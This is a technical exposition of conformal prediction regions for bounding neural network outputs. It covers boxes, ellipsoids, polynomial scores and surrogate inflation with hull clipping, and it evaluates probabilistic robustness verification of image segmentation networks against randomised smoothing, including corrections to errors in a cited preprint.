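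Ellipsoids do not suit every distribution. For two independent outputs that are uniform between −1 and 1, 95% coverage requires a box of area 3.8 or a disc of area about 4.5. *Adaptive inference with random ellipsoids through Conformal Conditional Linear Expectation* (Henderson, Mazoyer and Gamboa, 2024) proves that its ellipsoids have less volume than balls, but it assumes that the distribution is elliptical.

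*Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression* (Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) fits a family of regions that includes both boxes and ellipsoids. The score multiplies the deviation y − c from the centre c by a matrix, raises the absolute value of each coordinate to a power p, adds these up and takes the p-th root. With p = 2 the region is an ellipsoid, and as p grows it approaches a box. The method chooses the centre, matrix and p that minimise the volume of a region containing the required share of a training sample. In the paper's illustrations, it selects p = 1.98 for normally distributed data and p = 0.94 for exponentially distributed data.

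An analyst can also start from a predicted region. *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026) predicts a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides, and defines the score as the smallest enlargement that makes the zonotope contain the output.

All of these regions are in one piece, but a network's outputs may form several clusters. In *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*, Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi use a polynomial score that can describe separate pieces. Let v(y) be the list of all products of powers of the outputs up to total degree d. For two outputs and d = 2, it consists of 1, y₁, y₂, y₁y₂, y₁² and y₂². Averaging v(y)v(y)ᵀ over the training sample gives a matrix M̂, and the score is

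v(y)ᵀ M̂⁻¹ v(y).

This polynomial, the reciprocal of the Christoffel function, tends to be small where training outputs are dense and large where they are sparse. For d = 1, it equals the squared Mahalanobis distance plus 1, so the region is an ellipsoid. Higher degrees allow curved and disconnected regions.

Their main example is a system with two state variables whose reachable set consists of four separate squares. They draw 10,000 outputs, fit the polynomial to 8,000 and take the largest score among the other 2,000 as the threshold, which limits the missed fraction to about 0.002 with 99% confidence. They also repeat the procedure 1,000 times with only 200 calibration outputs, which raises the bound to about 0.02. The missed fraction exceeds this bound in six repetitions, fewer than the roughly ten that 99% confidence allows.

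These more flexible shapes need much larger training samples as the number of outputs grows. The matrix M̂ has one row for each product in v(y), and it has no inverse unless the training sample contains at least that many runs. For a polynomial of degree 2 in 1,000 outputs, that means 501,501 training runs. For BiSeNet, even an ellipsoid from the sample covariance would need more than 8.29 million training runs, and the covariance matrix would have about 34 trillion distinct entries. Some methods get the covariance from a model instead. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026), for instance, uses a covariance predicted by Bayesian regression. A box needs only a centre and a width for each output, and *Conformal Multi-Target Hyperrectangles* (2024) says that boxes are also easier to visualise than ellipsoids in more than two dimensions.

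### Same guarantee, different volume

The guarantee is valid for every one of these shapes, because the calibration scores and the score of a new output come from the same distribution whatever formula the analyst fixed beforehand. The volume does depend on the formula. The smallest region with a given coverage consists of the points where the output density is highest, so an ideal score would rise as the density falls. Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets*, splits the excess volume of a region R into two parts. Let R* be the smallest region with coverage 1 − ε, and let t be the density at its boundary. Then

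volume(R) − volume(R*) = (coverage(R) − (1 − ε)) / t + excess mass.

The first term is the volume R gains by covering more than the target. The excess mass measures the error in R's shape, which comes from including points where the density is below t or leaving out points where it is above t.

Tebjou and his co-authors measured how much a region's shape can matter. They built regions for the four squares with several scores, using 2,000 calibration outputs and the same bound on the missed fraction each time, and measured what share of the unreachable area in a surrounding square each region included. With the polynomial score, this share fell from 49.5% at degree 6 to 7.2% at degree 18. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, gave 3.4%. An isolation forest, which scores a point by how quickly random splits separate it from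 the others, gave 92.9%. The guarantee does not reflect these differences. The best score also depends on the data. When the researchers added outliers to the training sample, the polynomial score was much more robust than the local outlier factor.

### Why boxes become loose

Hashemi and colleagues give two reasons why boxes become too large in high dimensions, which also appear in VeriVITAL's documentation. First, a box often fits the shape of the output distribution poorly. Second, as the dimension grows, many more output distributions could have produced the same calibration scores. Conformal inference is valid for all of these distributions, which they conclude makes it overly conservative.

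However, the number of compatible distributions does not raise the threshold. With continuous scores, the coverage has the same beta distribution for every compatible score distribution and in every dimension. An analyst who knew the exact distribution of the scores could replace the calibrated threshold with the exact quantile, which would remove the safety margin for sampling error. But the box would keep its proportions and any empty corners.

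A box can be the smallest region with a given coverage, even in 1,000 dimensions. If 1,000 independent outputs are uniform between −1 and 1, a box centred at zero with equal widths and 95% coverage has 95% of the volume of the cube of possible outputs. No region with the same coverage can be smaller, because the density is the same everywhere in the cube. But many other distributions could have produced the same scores.

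A box can also be very loose in two dimensions if the outputs are strongly correlated. For two normally distributed outputs with a standard deviation of 1, the ellipse with 95% coverage has an area of 18.8 if they are uncorrelated, 8.2 if their correlation is 0.9 and 2.7 if it is 0.99. A box with 95% coverage has an area of at least 15.4 however strong the correlation, because each of its two intervals has to cover at least 95%.

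An experiment by Hashemi and colleagues also suggests that shape is the cause. For a network with 784 inputs and two outputs, they compared a box with a smaller, more closely fitting region, and calibrated both to the same guarantee with 200,000 samples. In a million new runs, 13 outputs fell outside the box and 12 fell outside the smaller region. The average expected from the beta distribution is 15.

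The argument about compatible distributions is still partly right. A list of largest deviations doesn't show which corners of the box are empty, so the analyst cannot safely remove any of them using the scores alone. She has to learn the shape from the training sample, and the number of samples this takes depends on the dimension. For densities with a certain degree of smoothness, Ohn's lower bound on the excess mass shrinks only as n^(−4/(4 + d)), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of samples and d is the number of outputs plus the number of input variables on which the region depends. Halving this bound takes about 3.4 times as many samples when d = 3, and more than 10^75 times as many when d = 1,001. This is a worst case, and an analyst who knows something about the structure of the outputs may do far better.

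A box can be too loose to show that a segmentation network's label for a pixel never changes. Suppose the pixel's logit for road varies between 5 and 9, and its logit for sky is always 1 lower, so the network always labels the pixel as road. The box gives only the separate ranges, 5 to 9 and 4 to 8, which overlap, so it cannot rule out a switch to sky. A region that captures how the logits vary together could rule it out. One way to get such a region is to take its shape from a simpler model of the network and use a box only for that model's errors.

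## Using a simpler model and bounding its error

To show that the pixel keeps its road label, we need a region in which the sky logit is always 1 below the road logit. The line segment of all pairs (z, z − 1), with z between 5 and 9, is such a region. A real network rarely follows such a simple rule exactly, but it may stay close to one, and calibration can bound the difference. Suppose that in the required fraction of runs neither logit differs from the rule by more than 0.3. In those runs the road logit exceeds the sky logit by at least 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the pixel keeps its label.

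Hashemi and colleagues build a general method on this idea. They use the training sample to construct a surrogate g, a map that approximates the network f and whose own deterministic reachable set R_g they can compute. They then treat the error q(x) = f(x) − g(x) as if it were the output of a network, and calibrate a plain box B for it. The region for f is the Minkowski sum of the two sets, which consists of every sum of a point from one and a point from the other:

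R_g ⊕ B = { a + b : a ∈ R_g, b ∈ B }.

In the road and sky example, B is a square that extends 0.3 to each side of zero. Centring a copy of this square on every point of the segment gives a narrow band around the segment. Enlarging the surrogate's reachable set this way is called inflation.

### Why the guarantee carries over

For every x in I, f(x) = g(x) + q(x) and g(x) lies in R_g, so f(x) lies in R_g ⊕ B whenever q(x) lies in B. The coverage of R_g ⊕ B is therefore at least that of B, so if B has coverage at least 1 − ε with confidence 1 − δ, R_g ⊕ B does too.

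The guarantee holds even if g is inaccurate, provided that R_g contains every output of g, the analyst fixes g before calibration, and the calibration inputs come from W. If g is a poor approximation, the errors are larger, so the box grows to contain them and the guarantee covers a larger region.

The plain box is the special case in which g always returns the same point c, so R_g is that single point and the errors are the deviations from c. A surrogate can also be worse than a constant. For example, suppose the toy network returns the absolute value of x, with x uniform between −1 and 1, and the surrogate is g(x) = x. The surrogate's outputs run from −1 to 1. The error is 0 for positive x and rises to 2 as x falls to −1, with an average of 0.5. A symmetric interval around that average must run from about −1 to 2 to contain nearly all the errors. Adding it to the surrogate's output range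 gives a region from about −2 to 3, while the plain interval runs from about 0 to 1. Both are valid, but the surrogate's region is five times as long.

The inflated region can have higher coverage than the error box B, because an output whose error lies outside B may still be close enough to another point of R_g to fall in the region. The beta distribution from the calibration therefore describes the coverage of B exactly when the scores are continuous, but gives only a lower bound on the coverage of the inflated region.

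### A small ReLU network as the surrogate

The version Hashemi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 uses a small ReLU network as the surrogate. Because a network that output all 8,294,400 logits directly would be large, VeriVITAL's documentation describes training in two stages. The first finds the N directions in which the training outputs vary most, where N is far smaller than the number of logits, and stores them as the columns of a matrix A. The second trains a ReLU network g₂ that maps the perturbation coefficients λ, which determine how much each chosen channel darkens, to N numbers. Multiplying A by these numbers gives a full vector of logits, so the surrogate is g(λ) = A g₂(λ).

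NNV computes the surrogate's reachable set with star sets. A star set consists of all points

c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_k v_k

whose coefficients α satisfy a given list of linear inequalities. The point c is the centre and the vectors v are the basis vectors. The box of darkened photographs is a star set with one basis vector for each channel that may darken, and with inequalities that keep each coefficient between −1 and 1. A linear layer multiplies the centre and the basis vectors by its weights and adds its constant terms to the centre. The inequalities stay as they are, so this step is exact.

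A ReLU neuron needs more work if its input z can be negative or positive, say anywhere from l to u. The exact-star technique splits the star set at z = 0. The approx-star technique keeps the set whole and adds a new coefficient β for the neuron's output, with the inequalities

β ≥ 0, β ≥ z and β ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These confine the pair (z, β) to a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. In the toy network, the neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so the upper limits on their outputs are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1 for every x, and the star set gives a range of 0 to 1 for the sum of the outputs, which is the true range. Recording only each neuron's range gave 0 to 2. The star set is still an approximation, because at x = 0 it allows any output from 0 to 1, although the network returns 0.

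The surrogate can also be linear. VeriVITAL's *Conformal Prediction Setup* recommends a linear surrogate, which trains faster, when the network is almost linear over the perturbation region, and a ReLU surrogate when the network is highly nonlinear. A linear surrogate has no ReLU neurons to split or approximate, so its star set is exact.

These surrogates are hard to use when many input dimensions vary. According to VeriVITAL, the method falls back to the plain box for very high perturbation dimensions so that it stays scalable. One obstacle is the time needed to solve linear programs, which maximise or minimise a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The verifier may have to solve them to find how far a neuron's input can range, and VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods* notes that they can dominate the computation time for large networks. For the photograph with 124,416 varying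 channels, each linear program would have at least 124,416 unknowns, even if the surrogate had only a few neurons.

Training is another obstacle. Suppose a logit were an exactly linear function of the 124,416 channel values, with all channels equally important. A sample of 4,000 training runs would give 4,000 equations for 124,416 unknown weights. The solution with the smallest norm would explain only about 4,000/124,416, or 3%, of the variance in new outputs, so its errors would be almost as large as those from predicting a constant.

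Even a perfect surrogate could give a very large region, because R_g has to include g's output for every input in the box, even the rare cases that a probabilistic set may leave out. In the linear example, the logit is most extreme when every channel is at the end of its range that pushes the logit in the same direction. For n equally important channels that vary uniformly and independently, this extreme is √(3n) standard deviations from the centre. With 124,416 channels, it is 611 standard deviations away, whereas a plain interval calibrated on 8,000 runs would extend only about 3.7. If only 300 channels affected the logit, the extreme would still be 30 standard deviations away.

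### Clipping outputs to the hull of the training sample

In their preprint with the BiSeNet experiments, Hashemi and colleagues use a surrogate that requires neither training nor the propagation of sets. It runs the network f and, if the output lies outside the convex hull of the training outputs, moves it into the hull. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training outputs, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For points on a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

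The researchers call the step that moves the output a clipping block. For an output y and training outputs y₁, …, y_t, it finds the weights α₁, …, α_t and the number s that solve the following linear program:

minimise s subject to −s ≤ y(k) − Σ α_j y_j(k) ≤ s for every coordinate k, with every α_j ≥ 0 and Σ α_j = 1.

The clipped output is Σ α_j y_j. If y is already in the hull, s is zero and the output doesn't change. Otherwise, the program finds a point in the hull that minimises the largest coordinate error, which suits a region built from intervals. Minimising Euclidean distance instead requires a quadratic program, which ran out of memory on a set of retinal images, even on a machine with 540 GB of RAM. An iterative alternative overloaded the processor with threads, while the linear programs ran stably.

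Whatever f returns, the clipped output g(x) is a weighted average of training outputs, so it lies in their hull. The hull therefore contains g(x) for every x in I, which makes it a deterministic reachable set for g. The definition allows the hull to contain points that g never returns, and it may do so. The surrogate is simpler than the network only in that we know a set containing all its outputs, since computing g(x) requires running f and then solving a linear program.

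The hull also avoids the problem with improbable inputs. An input in a far corner of the box may produce an output far outside the hull. The clipping block moves that output back to the hull, which leaves a large error, but calibration may exclude such errors because these inputs are so rare under W.

The hull alone is usually too small to be the region. A new output lies outside the hull of t training outputs exactly when it would be a corner of the hull of all t + 1. If all the outputs come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability that a new output lies outside is the average fraction of corners among t + 1 outputs. Hashemi and colleagues expect most training outputs to be corners in high dimensions, so they keep all 4,000 instead of searching for the corners. If they are right, most new outputs also lie outside the hull, and the region's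 coverage depends heavily on the error box.

### Finding the main directions one at a time

Clipping full logit vectors would be impractical for BiSeNet. The analyst would have to solve a linear program with about 16.6 million inequalities, two per logit, for each of the 8,000 calibration runs. The 4,000 training outputs would take up about 133 GB at four bytes per number. The researchers therefore clip a short summary of the logits made with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most and describes each point by its position along them.

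The usual calculation uses the covariance matrix, which is far too large for BiSeNet. Deflation avoids that matrix by finding the directions one at a time. Starting with vectors z₁, …, z_t equal to the training outputs, it repeats two steps:

1. Find the direction a of length 1 that maximises the average of (aᵀz_j)², by making repeated small improvements to a.
2. Subtract from each z_j its component along a, so that z_j becomes z_j − (aᵀz_j)a.

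The subtraction removes everything the first direction describes, so the next search finds the best direction at right angles to it. After N rounds, the directions form the columns of A. Each output y then has the summary v = Aᵀy, which consists of N numbers, and the surrogate becomes

g(x) = A · CLP(Aᵀf(x)),

where CLP is the clipping block for the hull of the training summaries. With N = 100, for example, each linear program would have 200 error inequalities instead of 16.6 million. Multiplying by A turns weighted averages of summaries into the same weighted averages of full vectors, so the surrogate's reachable set is the convex hull of the t points Av_j.

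Hashemi and colleagues argue that the search for each direction always finds the best one, because the quantity it maximises has no local maximum that is not also global. The coverage guarantee does not depend on this, because the analyst fixes A before calibration and the error q includes whatever the N directions leave out. A bad set of directions, like a badly trained network, only makes the error box larger.

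In the example with two outputs, the five training outputs deviate from their centre (10, 3) by (−4, −2), (−2, 0), (0, −1), (2, 1) and (4, 2). Starting the deflation from these deviations gives the first direction (0.906, 0.424), which accounts for 97% of the variance. We keep only this direction, so the hull is a line segment from (5.95, 1.10) to (14.05, 4.90).

The calibration output (15, 4.6) has a summary beyond the upper end of the segment. The clipping block moves it to that end, which leaves an error of (0.95, −0.30). The output (12, 5.2) needs no clipping, but the surrogate returns (12.49, 4.16) because it ignores the second direction, so the error is (−0.49, 1.04). Suppose the analyst decided beforehand to centre the error box at zero, give both coordinates the same width and use the largest of the nine scores. The threshold is then 1.04, the score of (12, 5.2). Placing a square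 of half-width 1.04 around every point of the segment gives a region of area 29, compared with 50 for the plain box and 27 for the ellipse, with the same guarantee. Like the ellipse, the new region excludes the point (6, 5).

### The error box and the label test

In general, the error box is a product of intervals,

B = [c(1) − σ₁, c(1) + σ₁] × … × [c(n) − σ_n, c(n) + σ_n],

where c is now the average error in a sample drawn before calibration, and σ_k is the width for coordinate k multiplied by the calibrated threshold. The preprint prints a different formula, c + Σ β_iσ_ie_i, where e_i is the unit vector along coordinate i and the coefficients β_i are at least zero and sum to 1. That formula describes a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. With two outputs and c = 0, it gives only the segment between (σ₁, 0) and (0, σ₂), which doesn't even contain an error of zero.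 A region built from it would not have the stated guarantee. The error appears to be confined to the notation, because the bounds that the preprint derives for individual logits are those of a product of intervals.

These bounds take little computation. In each coordinate k, the hull runs from the smallest value among the t points Av_j, lb(k), to the largest, ub(k). The inflated region then limits the logit to the interval from lb(k) + c(k) − σ_k to ub(k) + c(k) + σ_k. Hashemi and colleagues compare these intervals to decide whether a pixel can change its label. If the lowest possible value for one class is above the highest possible values for all the others, the pixel has that class's label for every output in the region.

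This test ignores how the logits vary together within the region. In the road and sky example, the intervals of 4.7 to 9.3 for road and 3.7 to 8.3 for sky overlap, although every point of the band has a higher logit for road. The analyst could instead find the smallest value of the road logit minus the sky logit over the whole region. A linear expression takes its smallest value over a hull at one of the hull's corners, so she can find the smallest difference among the t points Av_j, add c(road) − c(sky), and subtract σ_road + σ_sky. If the result is positive, the road logit is higher than the sky logit everywhere in the region. For BiSeNet, comparing the predicted class with its 11 rivals at all 691,200 pixels would take about 30 billion subtractions for 4,000 training outputs, which is modest work for a GPU. The guarantee covers the whole region, so the analyst could make all of these comparisons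 without more samples.

### A test with two outputs

Hashemi and colleagues compared a plain box with a smaller region from the clipping block on a network with 784 inputs, two outputs, and 60 hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons each. They drew the inputs uniformly between 0 and 1. Both calibrations used m = 200,000 and ℓ = 199,998, which for ε = 0.0001 gives a confidence of 0.9999995.

The researchers set the centre and widths of the plain box from 10,000 training outputs. For the clipped region, they built the hull from 4,000 outputs and set the widths of the error box from a separate sample of 10,000. They needed the separate sample because the outputs used to build the hull all have an error of zero. The network's output has only two dimensions, so no directions need to be dropped and all of those outputs lie in the hull.

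Of the million new outputs, 13 fell outside the plain box and 12 fell outside the clipped region. The expected count from the beta distribution is 15, and up to 100 were permitted. For the clipped region, 15 is an upper limit on the expected count, because its coverage can be higher than the error box's.

The agreement is good, but it is a weak test of the theory. The missed fraction varies from one calibration to the next, and the number of misses in a million runs varies further by chance. Together these give a standard deviation of about 9.5 around the expected 15 misses for the box, so a count of 5 or 25 would also have been unremarkable. The difference between 13 misses and 12 is too small to show which region is better. The clipped region has the advantage of following the outputs more closely in the researchers' plot.

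Inflation was probably necessary even with only two output dimensions. If the outputs were normally distributed, the hull of 4,000 of them would have about a dozen corners, and roughly 0.3% of new outputs would fall outside it, about thirty times the permitted fraction.

The researchers also calibrated a second plain box to a target coverage of 99.9998%, using 8,464,287 runs and the second-largest score. One of the million new outputs fell outside it. The expected number is 0.24, and the chance of at least one is about one in five. The fraction of outputs allowed outside this box was 50 times smaller than for the first, and it used a calibration sample 42 times larger. Samples of this size are practical for a small network, but BiSeNet takes much longer to run.

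## Measured results on image segmentation networks

Users of a segmentation network usually care more about whether the labels in an image can change than about the logits. Researchers who apply calibrated regions to these networks therefore use each region to classify every pixel by whether its label can change, and then count the pixels in each class.

### How a pixel gets its verdict

A pixel's label is the class with the largest logit, and the calibrated region limits each logit to an interval. Hashemi and colleagues take the class whose interval has the highest lower bound and check whether that bound is above the upper bounds of the pixel's other intervals. If it isn't, they mark the pixel unknown. If it is, that class has the largest logit everywhere in the region. They then mark the pixel robust if the class matches the network's label for the unperturbed image, and non-robust if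 it doesn't.

In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, Hashemi and colleagues show a pixel with logits of 0.6923 for sky and 0.5236 for tree, the two highest shown. Suppose the region gives both logits intervals of the same half-width, centered on these values, and all other classes stay lower. If the half-width is below 0.084, the intervals do not overlap and the pixel is robust. With a half-width of 0.1, sky runs from 0.5923 to 0.7923 and tree from 0.4236 to 0.6236, so the intervals overlap and the pixel is unknown. If the perturbations instead lifted the whole interval for traffic sign above all the others, the pixel would be non-robust.

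An unknown verdict doesn't show that the label can change, because the region may be larger than necessary and comparing separate intervals ignores how the logits vary together, as in the earlier road and sky example. A non-robust verdict means that the label differs from the original for every output in the region. This is a stronger finding than in common usage, where a single label-changing input makes a network non-robust.

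Some networks return only one logit per pixel, such as those that separate lung from background. For these networks, a pixel's label is constant over the region if the logit's whole interval lies on one side of the threshold between the two labels.

The robustness value is the percentage of an image's pixels that are robust. It measures how stable the labels are, but a stable label can still be wrong. For example, a network that labelled every pixel of every photograph as road would have a robustness value of 100%.

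### One statement about all the certified pixels

Call a pixel certified if its verdict is robust. The guarantee for one image is

Pr[ Pr[ every certified pixel keeps its label ] ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the inner probability is over perturbed versions of the image drawn from W.

The inner event covers all the certified pixels at once, so with ε = 0.001, every certified label stays the same in at least 99.9% of perturbed images. A separate guarantee for each pixel would be much weaker. If each of BiSeNet's 691,200 pixels could change its label in 0.1% of perturbed images, an average of 691 pixels might change per image. The joint guarantee holds because no certified label changes when the output lies in the calibrated region. For the same reason, the analyst can use that region to decide which pixels to certify.

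In the remaining 0.1% of perturbed images, the guarantee doesn't limit how many certified pixels may change.

The guarantee also applies to one image at a time. Hashemi and colleagues average the robustness value over 200 test images, and one of their stated aims is to compute this average with strong probabilistic guarantees. But with 8,000 calibration runs and the second-largest score as the threshold, each image has up to a 0.30% chance of getting a region that falls short of its target coverage. If the calibrations are independent, the chance that all 200 regions reach the target could be as low as 55%. Using the largest score instead would raise that lower bound to about 94%. Calibration on each image also does not show how well the 200 images represent the others that a network will process.

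### Four networks

The experiments in Hashemi and colleagues' preprint used chest X-rays, retinal images from the OCTA-500 collection, and street scenes from CamVid and Cityscapes. In every case one calibration score lies above the threshold, so ℓ = m − 1. The confidences in the table come from the binomial sum.

| Images | Network | Parameters | Logits per image | m | Coverage | Confidence | Minutes per image |
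|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | UNet1 | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 5.6 |
| OCTA-500 | UNet2 | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 9.8 |
| CamVid | BiSeNet | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 8,000 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 18.3 |
| Cityscapes | HRNetV2 | 65.9 million | 2,490,368 | 921 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 3.5 |

The preprint gives a confidence of 0.997 for Cityscapes too, but the correct value is 0.99902. With m = 921 and ε = 0.01, the chance of drawing no extreme outputs is 0.000096 and the chance of drawing exactly one is 0.000888. The confidence is one minus the sum of these. About 800 runs would have been enough for 0.997, while 920 is the smallest number that gives 0.999, so the researchers probably chose the sample size for 0.999 and printed the wrong figure.

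The researchers used the region with the clipping block for the first three networks and the plain box for HRNetV2. The largest network had the shortest run time mainly because its coverage target was lower. Reaching 0.999 coverage with the same confidence would take 9,230 calibration runs, about ten times as many. That would take around 35 minutes per image if the time grows in proportion to the number of runs.

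Run time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process an image and on the number of calibration runs. Hashemi and colleagues found that run time changed only slightly with the size and dimension of the perturbation. Network size predicts run time poorly. The retinal images have about a third as many pixels as the chest X-rays, and UNet2 has about a third as many parameters as UNet1, yet each retinal image took longer than each chest X-ray. For BiSeNet, the 18.3 minutes per image covers 4,000 training runs, 8,000 calibration runs and all other calculations, or about 0.09 seconds per run. Repeating this for 200 test images takes 61 hours at each perturbation setting if one machine processes the images one at a time.

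The researchers perturbed the images in two ways. In the first, they changed the whole image by up to a set limit and plotted the average robustness value as they raised the limit. The limit applied to the Euclidean length of the change for CamVid and the chest X-rays, and to the largest change in any one value for the retinal images. In the second, they darkened randomly chosen bright pixels, with the magnitude e fixed at 5/255, and increased the number of pixels. In their illustrations, about 1% and 6% of the pixels in an image are darkened.

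In the darkening results, e = 5/255 is presumably the width of the range of darkening. It cannot be the largest change to a pixel, because the strongest darkening makes channels that start above 150/255 fully black. Every chosen channel would then be within about 5 intensity levels of black, and the input set would not include the original photograph. The region would describe how the logits vary among images whose chosen pixels are already nearly black, while the verdicts compare the labels of those images with the original's labels. A pixel would be non-robust if the blackening itself changes its label, regardless of the small variation that remains.

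Hashemi and colleagues also tested all four collections in their NeurIPS 2025 paper and reported reliable guarantees with less excess size than traditional methods produce. Their slides add M2NIST, a much smaller problem with 59,136 logits per image.

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2021) had already extended deterministic verification methods from image classifiers to segmentation networks. This required new reachability analysis for layers such as transposed convolutions, which enlarge a coarse grid of features into a finer one. NNV and α,β-CROWN both ran out of memory on UNet1, UNet2 and BiSeNet, so there are no deterministic verdicts for these experiments. Without them, we can't tell how many of the unknown pixels have labels that never change.

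### A million further runs of BiSeNet

To see how loose a region was, Hashemi and colleagues drew about a million more perturbed versions of one CamVid photograph, with 6% of its pixels darkened. They checked only this case because a million runs, at 0.09 seconds each, take about 25 hours.

Over the new runs, the ranges between each logit's lowest and highest values had a total width equal to 53% of the total width of the calibrated intervals. This is a good result for 12,000 runs and more than eight million logits. Slightly narrower intervals might still have met the target, since the observed ranges contain all million outputs and the target allows the region to miss a thousand.

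Only about 3 outputs per million fell outside the intervals, while the guarantee permits 1,000 and the beta distribution predicts an average of 250 for the error box. If the intervals had the same coverage as the error box, three or fewer misses per million would happen in only about one calibration in 1,600, so luck is an unlikely explanation. More likely, many outputs with errors outside the box still fall within the intervals, because the intervals also include the full range of the surrogate's outputs. The region therefore covers far more than the analyst asked for, but it is also somewhat wider. Hashemi and colleagues nonetheless see the presence of any misses as a promising sign that the intervals are not too wide.

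The width ratio doesn't measure how many pixels are unknown only because the intervals are too wide. Doubling the intervals doesn't change the verdict for a pixel whose largest logit is far above the rest, but it can when two classes are nearly tied.

This test also includes no plain box, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the clipping block. On Cityscapes, the researchers tried both and found approximately equal results, so they used the box there because it takes less computation. Their clearest evidence that the clipping block helps still comes from the network with two outputs.

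### Randomised smoothing

Hashemi and colleagues compared the plain box with randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) adapted it to segmentation. Randomised smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the network, and repeats this many times. A pixel's smoothed label is the class it receives most often under this noise.

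A small change to the image can change the smoothed label only if the vote was close. Suppose that under noise centred on the image x, a pixel gets the label road with probability p, which is greater than one half. Moving to another image at distance r shifts the centre of the noise by r. This lowers the probability of road the most if a flat boundary separates the images labelled road from the rest and the shift points straight across it. Let Φ be the distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and write p as Φ(z). In this worst case the shift lowers the probability from Φ(z) to Φ(z − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σz. The smoothed label is therefore road for every image within a distance of

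σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, including any image that an adversary might choose.

The analyst can only estimate p from noisy runs, and p differs from pixel to pixel. SegCertify, the method of Fischer and colleagues, uses a fixed threshold τ to certify many pixels for the same radius. It certifies a pixel only if the runs show that its most common label has a probability of at least τ, and it abstains on the rest. The radius is then σ · Φ⁻¹(τ). For example, with σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, it is 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.169.

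SegCertify tests each pixel separately and combines the results with a correction such as Bonferroni's. Hashemi and colleagues argue that the union bound makes guarantees deteriorate rapidly in segmentation, which is true if each pixel has to meet a stricter coverage target, as in the earlier calculation for separate logit intervals. SegCertify instead keeps the threshold τ the same for every pixel and divides only the permitted chance of failure. Suppose the total permitted chance of failure is 0.1% and each pixel keeps the same label in every noisy run. Showing that the label's probability is at least 0.75 then takes 25 runs for one pixel and 65 runs for all 131,072 pixels in HRNetV2's output. Smoothing leaves pixels uncertified mainly because their labels are unstable under the noise.

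Anani and colleagues (2024) reduced abstentions with AdaptiveCertify, which can give an unstable pixel a broader class from a hierarchy instead of abstaining. Hashemi and colleagues took their figures for both smoothing methods from that work. They ran the plain box on the same HRNetV2 model with 200 Cityscapes images and the same radii, and got the following percentages of uncertified pixels.

| σ | τ | Calibrated box | AdaptiveCertify | SegCertify | Radius |
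|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.064% | 5% | 7% | 0.169 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.073% | 9% | 12% | 0.411 |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.068% | 10% | 14% | 0.223 |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.073% | 18% | 22% | 0.543 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.071% | 15% | 26% | 0.337 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.076% | 28% | 39% | 0.822 |

The preprint's version of this table mistakenly credits SegCertify to Fiacchini and Alamo (2021), whose paper is about linear systems with correlated disturbances.

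### Why the percentages are not comparable

The box leaves about 80 to 500 times fewer pixels uncertified than the smoothing methods do, but its guarantee is different. Smoothing certifies a noise-averaged version of the network for every image within the radius, while the box certifies the original network for at least 99% of images drawn at random within the radius. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but they treat unknown and abstained pixels as conceptually equivalent and compare how many each method leaves to judge how conservative it is.

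A pixel can pass either test, the calibrated box or smoothing, and fail the other. Suppose the network labels a pixel as road throughout the ball of permitted images, except in a small region that a random draw hits one time in a million. The calibrated box may certify this pixel, although an attacker who finds the region can change the pixel's label. Now suppose the original network labels the pixel as road for every image in the ball, but adding Gaussian noise changes the label to sky half of the time, so smoothing will abstain.

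Noise is especially likely to cause abstentions because it is much larger than the perturbations under study. HRNetV2 takes 6,291,456 input values, so a typical noise vector has a length of about 2,500σ, roughly 3,700 times the certified radius when τ = 0.75 and 1,500 times when τ = 0.95. SegCertify abstains unless the label stays the same under this noise in at least a fraction τ of runs. The box only has to account for random perturbations no longer than the certified radius, which barely change the network's outputs.

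The table is consistent with this explanation. At τ = 0.75, the uncertified share for SegCertify rises from 7% to 26% as σ doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. At σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.95, the radius is larger than in either of those cases but the share is only 12%, so the noise level matters more than the radius. For the box, the share grows by less than a fifth while the radius grows almost fivefold, so the size of the perturbation seems to account for few of the box's unknown pixels.

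Hashemi and colleagues also restate the smoothing guarantee too strongly. They say the certified label keeps a probability of at least τ under noise centred on any image within the radius, but the derivation above supports only a probability above one half. If p is exactly τ at the original image, a worst-case shift of nearly the full radius lowers it almost to one half. The smoothed label stays the same, but a single noisy run near the edge of the ball may give another label almost half of the time.

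Against a deliberate attack, even AdaptiveCertify's 72% of certified pixels in the hardest setting may be more useful than the box's 99.92%. But AdaptiveCertify's guarantee requires deploying the smoothed network, which needs many noisy runs for each image. The box directly describes how the original network responds to random disturbances.

### The probabilistic mode in NNV3

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) builds the method into the third version of the NNV toolbox, where users can choose between deterministic and probabilistic analysis. In the probabilistic mode, NNV3 first searches random inputs for one that violates the property under test. Such an input is a counterexample and disproves the property. NNV3 also trains a surrogate, calibrates a bound on its error and stores the inflated region as a star set. The deterministic mode uses the same format, so the same code can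 check whether the region overlaps the unsafe outputs.

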